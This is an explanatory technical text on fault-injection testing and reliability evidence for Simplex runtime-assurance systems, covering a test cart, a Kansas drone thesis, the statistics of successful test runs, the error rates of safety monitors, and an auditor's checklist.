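| Crash | Kill the primary's program, then its operating system | The switch passes the backup's command | 80 ms |
| Hang | Make the primary repeat its last message, then freeze the monitor | The monitor rejects the old sequence number; the switch's timer expires | 80 ms |
| Late output | Delay the primary's commands in steps of 10 ms | Commands that miss their cycle never reach the motor, and shorter delays cause no switch | 80 ms |
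| Invalid number | Send infinity, "not a number" and commands out of range | The monitor rejects the command in the same cycle | 30 ms from the start of the cycle |
| Frozen sensor | Repeat one range reading while the cart moves at 10 m/s | An alarm latches and the backup brakes | 90 ms to the alarm |
| Biased sensor | Add 2 m at once, then 1 cm per reading | The residual reveals the jump, and a comparison with wheel rotations reveals the drift | 50 ms to the alarm for the jump, 2 s for the drift |
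| Lost power | Cut the supply to the primary's board, then to the monitor's | The brakes come on | 80 ms for the first; 50 ms to full braking for the second, if springs apply the brakes |
| Stuck actuator | Block the brake and hold the throttle open | A verified component notices that the cart isn't slowing, cuts motor power and applies a second brake | 100 ms from the first braking command to full braking |

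The sensor limits depend on how quickly the fault makes the estimate wrong. At 10 m/s with a reading every 40 ms, the first frozen reading is 0.4 m off, which is under the 0.6 m alarm threshold. If the estimator adds a quarter of the residual to its prediction, the second reading is about 0.7 m off and sets off the alarm while the estimate is only 0.1 m wrong. At 1 m/s the residual never gets near 0.6 m, so engineers have to repeat the test at several speeds and rely on the wheel comparison at low speeds. The limit for the drift is 2 s because an error growing by 1 cm per reading reaches the 0.5 m error bound in that time.

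The stuck-brake test is the most likely to expose a gap in the design. A cart with no second brake cannot pass it. If there is a second brake, it takes 50 ms to detect that the first has failed and another 50 ms for the second to build up force. The table counts this 100 ms from the first braking command, so the total is 50 ms longer than the usual brake delay, and the trigger distance has to allow for the difference. If the 100 ms started only after the first brake should have worked, all of it would be added to the usual delay.

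Engineers should inject each fault at random points in the cycle, with the processors fully loaded and the plant near the edge of the trigger set. A crash just after an approval leaves the old command in force longest, and a test that always injects the fault at the same point in the cycle may never produce that case. Engineers should also break the backup while the primary is healthy, to check that the alarm works.

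### The University of Kansas drone

Vivekanandan's master's thesis, *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describes a small fixed-wing drone with two boards. A powerful Nvidia board ran the primary under Linux, while a simple Arduino board with no operating system ran the monitor and backup in a loop 20 times a second. If the primary's output didn't arrive, the monitor waited one more 50 ms period before switching. If the primary crashed just after sending an output, the old command could therefore stay in force for at least 100 ms.

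The monitor switched if any of these five conditions failed:

1. The commands were within the range of the servo motors, which was 15 degrees either way for the ailerons and rudder and 20 for the elevator.
2. The estimated angle of attack and sideslip angle were within 30 degrees either way. A larger value suggested that the Kalman filter had diverged.
3. The USB connection to the Nvidia board was healthy.
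4. Once airborne, the drone was flying faster than its stall speed.
5. It was no more than 400 feet above the ground.

The third condition relied on a health report from the Nvidia board, which the design treated as untrusted. The fourth and fifth put the trigger at the safety limit itself, so a drone climbing through 400 feet has broken the limit before the backup can act. The thesis doesn't work out which states the backup could recover from.

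The first condition also shows why invalid numbers need their own test. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, every such comparison with "not a number" is false. A rule that accepts a command only if it lies between −15 and 15 degrees therefore correctly rejects "not a number". The thesis's program listing instead rejects a command if a scaled value is at least 1, so "not a number" passes. The listing calls a separate fault check first, so safety would depend on that check catching the invalid value.

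In the main test, Vivekanandan connected both boards to a flight simulator on a laptop and killed the primary 100 seconds into the flight. The monitor switched to the backup. The primary restarted at about 130 seconds, and the monitor returned control to it only after its outputs had settled. This tested detection, handover, restart and return on the real boards, but only for one kind of fault. The thesis gives no measured switching time.

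The flight test covered only switching between two high-performance controllers, both loaded onto the Nvidia board. The team disabled the monitor and backup, and an operator on the ground did the switching. The recorded accelerations, angles and speeds showed no sudden jumps.

| What a complete test would cover | Simulator with real boards | Real flight |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects a crashed primary | Yes | No, monitor disabled |
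| The backup flies the drone | Yes | No, backup disabled |
| Control passes smoothly between controllers | Yes, primary to backup and back | Only between two primaries |
| The monitor rejects late, invalid or unsafe commands | No test reported | No |
| The drone survives sensor or actuator faults | Outside the fault model | Outside the fault model |

In 2016 slides with the same title as the thesis, Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues listed crashes, lost connections, late outputs and invalid outputs as detectable, but said the monitor could not yet recognise unsafe states. The thesis added conditions for some of those states but reported no test of those conditions.

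The faults the team hit by accident are as informative as the one they injected. The backup's control model originally contained a division by zero that appeared only for certain sensor values. Automatic code generation swapped two sets of constants, an error that the design simulation missed and the test with real boards caught. During flight tests, pressure from the canopy broke a power cable to the USB hub, so the controller stopped receiving sensor values and the team had to land. In winter, ice covered the airspeed tube, which both controllers and the stall condition depended on, but the fault model excluded sensor faults.

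### What a run of successful tests can show

If each handover fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p after n tests without a failure. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the limit is roughly 3/n.

The 300 power cuts per setting on the wheel-motor prototype therefore put the failure probability for that fault below about 1 per cent. A single success, like the reported crash test on the Kansas drone, rules out only failure probabilities above 95 per cent. To show fewer than one failure in a million, engineers would need 3 million successes, which would take almost three years at one test every 30 seconds. One failure among the n trials raises the upper limit on the failure probability to about 4.7/n. A fix changes the system,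 so the count should then start again.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating the same crash from the same state a thousand times may be little better than running one trial, because deterministic software does the same thing each time.

Reliability growth models predict future failures from how quickly testers are finding and fixing bugs, but Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that these models can't remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". NASA describes computed failure probabilities of one in a billion or lower as "fictitious", because they usually mean that the analyst has missed a more likely way for the failure to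 happen.

Testing can still support a stronger reliability claim for a Simplex system than the same amount of testing could for a single controller. After 3,000 handovers without a failure, the probability that a handover fails is below about 1 in 1,000. If the primary needs rescuing once every 10,000 hours, a rescue fails at most about once every 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million hours of operation without an accident. The calculation from handover tests is valid only if the trials resemble real rescues and the estimate of how often rescues happen is good, and a proof has to cover the states that the trials leave out.

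### Treating the monitor as an imperfect sensor

A monitor can also detect a danger too late or miss it. Al-Eryani describes a 2026 article by Kaczmarek, *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops*, that models the monitor as a sensor with random errors. Kaczmarek uses the monitor's measured miss rate, its false-alarm rate and the distribution of its detection delays to derive an upper bound on the risk of failure over a limited period.

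We can combine such rates with a much simpler calculation than Kaczmarek's. Suppose the cart gets dangerously close to a wall ten times in 1,000 hours. Each time, the monitor misses the danger with probability 0.1 per cent and reacts too late with probability 0.2 per cent, and the backup is broken with probability 0.005 per cent. The chance of a collision on one approach is at most the sum of these three probabilities, 0.305 per cent, so over the 1,000 hours it is at most about 3 per cent. This calculation doesn't include false alarms.

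This kind of model shows where to spend effort. Here, better timing would help more than a more reliable backup. The model's weak point is its measured rates, because supporting even a miss rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 dangerous approaches without a miss.

A monitor's false-alarm rate in one setting may not hold in another. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose neural networks turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor, tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on validation data, had a rate of 26.5 per cent in the test, although it was good at ranking runs by how likely they were to fail. In one setting, its alarms were no better timed than random ones. All 262 failures in the data were timeouts, so a monitor could also score well just by reacting to long runs.

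Misses can also come in groups. If each check misses a danger 10 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, three checks in a row all miss it 0.1 per cent of the time. If a frozen sensor causes the misses, the chance that every check misses the danger stays at 10 per cent however often the monitor checks. The model also fails under attack, as Al-Eryani argues, because falsified readings have no error rate to measure.

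### Evidence to ask for and measurements to watch

Field data can show that an assumption has failed, but some assumptions take more data to refute than others. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) checks a safety function that must stay within fixed bounds and fall on average. One value outside the bounds proves a violation, but because random increases are normal, the monitor has to build up statistical evidence to show that the function isn't falling on average. Similarly, a single brake response of 60 ms disproves a 50 ms limit, while it takes many cases to establish that the monitor's miss rate has risen.

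Repeated statistical checks need a limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole testing period. If a weekly test on fresh data has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 93 per cent. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) warns that even an alarm rate below the theoretical limit doesn't establish that the safety function is valid.

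For each of the five implementation assumptions, an auditor should ask for the following evidence and check that someone is monitoring the corresponding measurement.

1. **The monitor reads the true state.** Ask for the error bound, the trials behind it, and the largest error that got past every check in the frozen-sensor and drift tests. If attacks are possible, ask how many sensors one break-in could corrupt. In the field, a residual above its limit or a lasting disagreement between two kinds of sensor means the bound no longer holds.
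2. **The switch happens in time.** Ask for delays measured at the actuator during fault injection, under full processor load, next to the delay used to set the trigger. In the field, watch for any part of the delay that exceeds its allowance, and for a steady fall in the smallest slack.
3. **The backup works when its turn comes.** Ask for this machine's last full handover test, the test interval, and a list of the failures that the self-tests can't find. In the field, a failed self-test, weaker braking than the model assumes or an overlong stopping distance means the proof no longer applies.
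4. **The monitor is intact.** Ask for proof that the program and constants on this machine match the verified version, and for a test in which the primary tried to overwrite them. In the field, watch for a changed checksum, an unexplained restart or a wrong answer to one of the stored test states.
5. **The actuators act only on the switch's output.** Ask for the wiring plan and a test in which every other port and network connection sent a throttle command while the switch was selecting the brake. In the field, compare the command that each actuator received with the one the switch logged. Any difference the designers can't account for means there may be another path.
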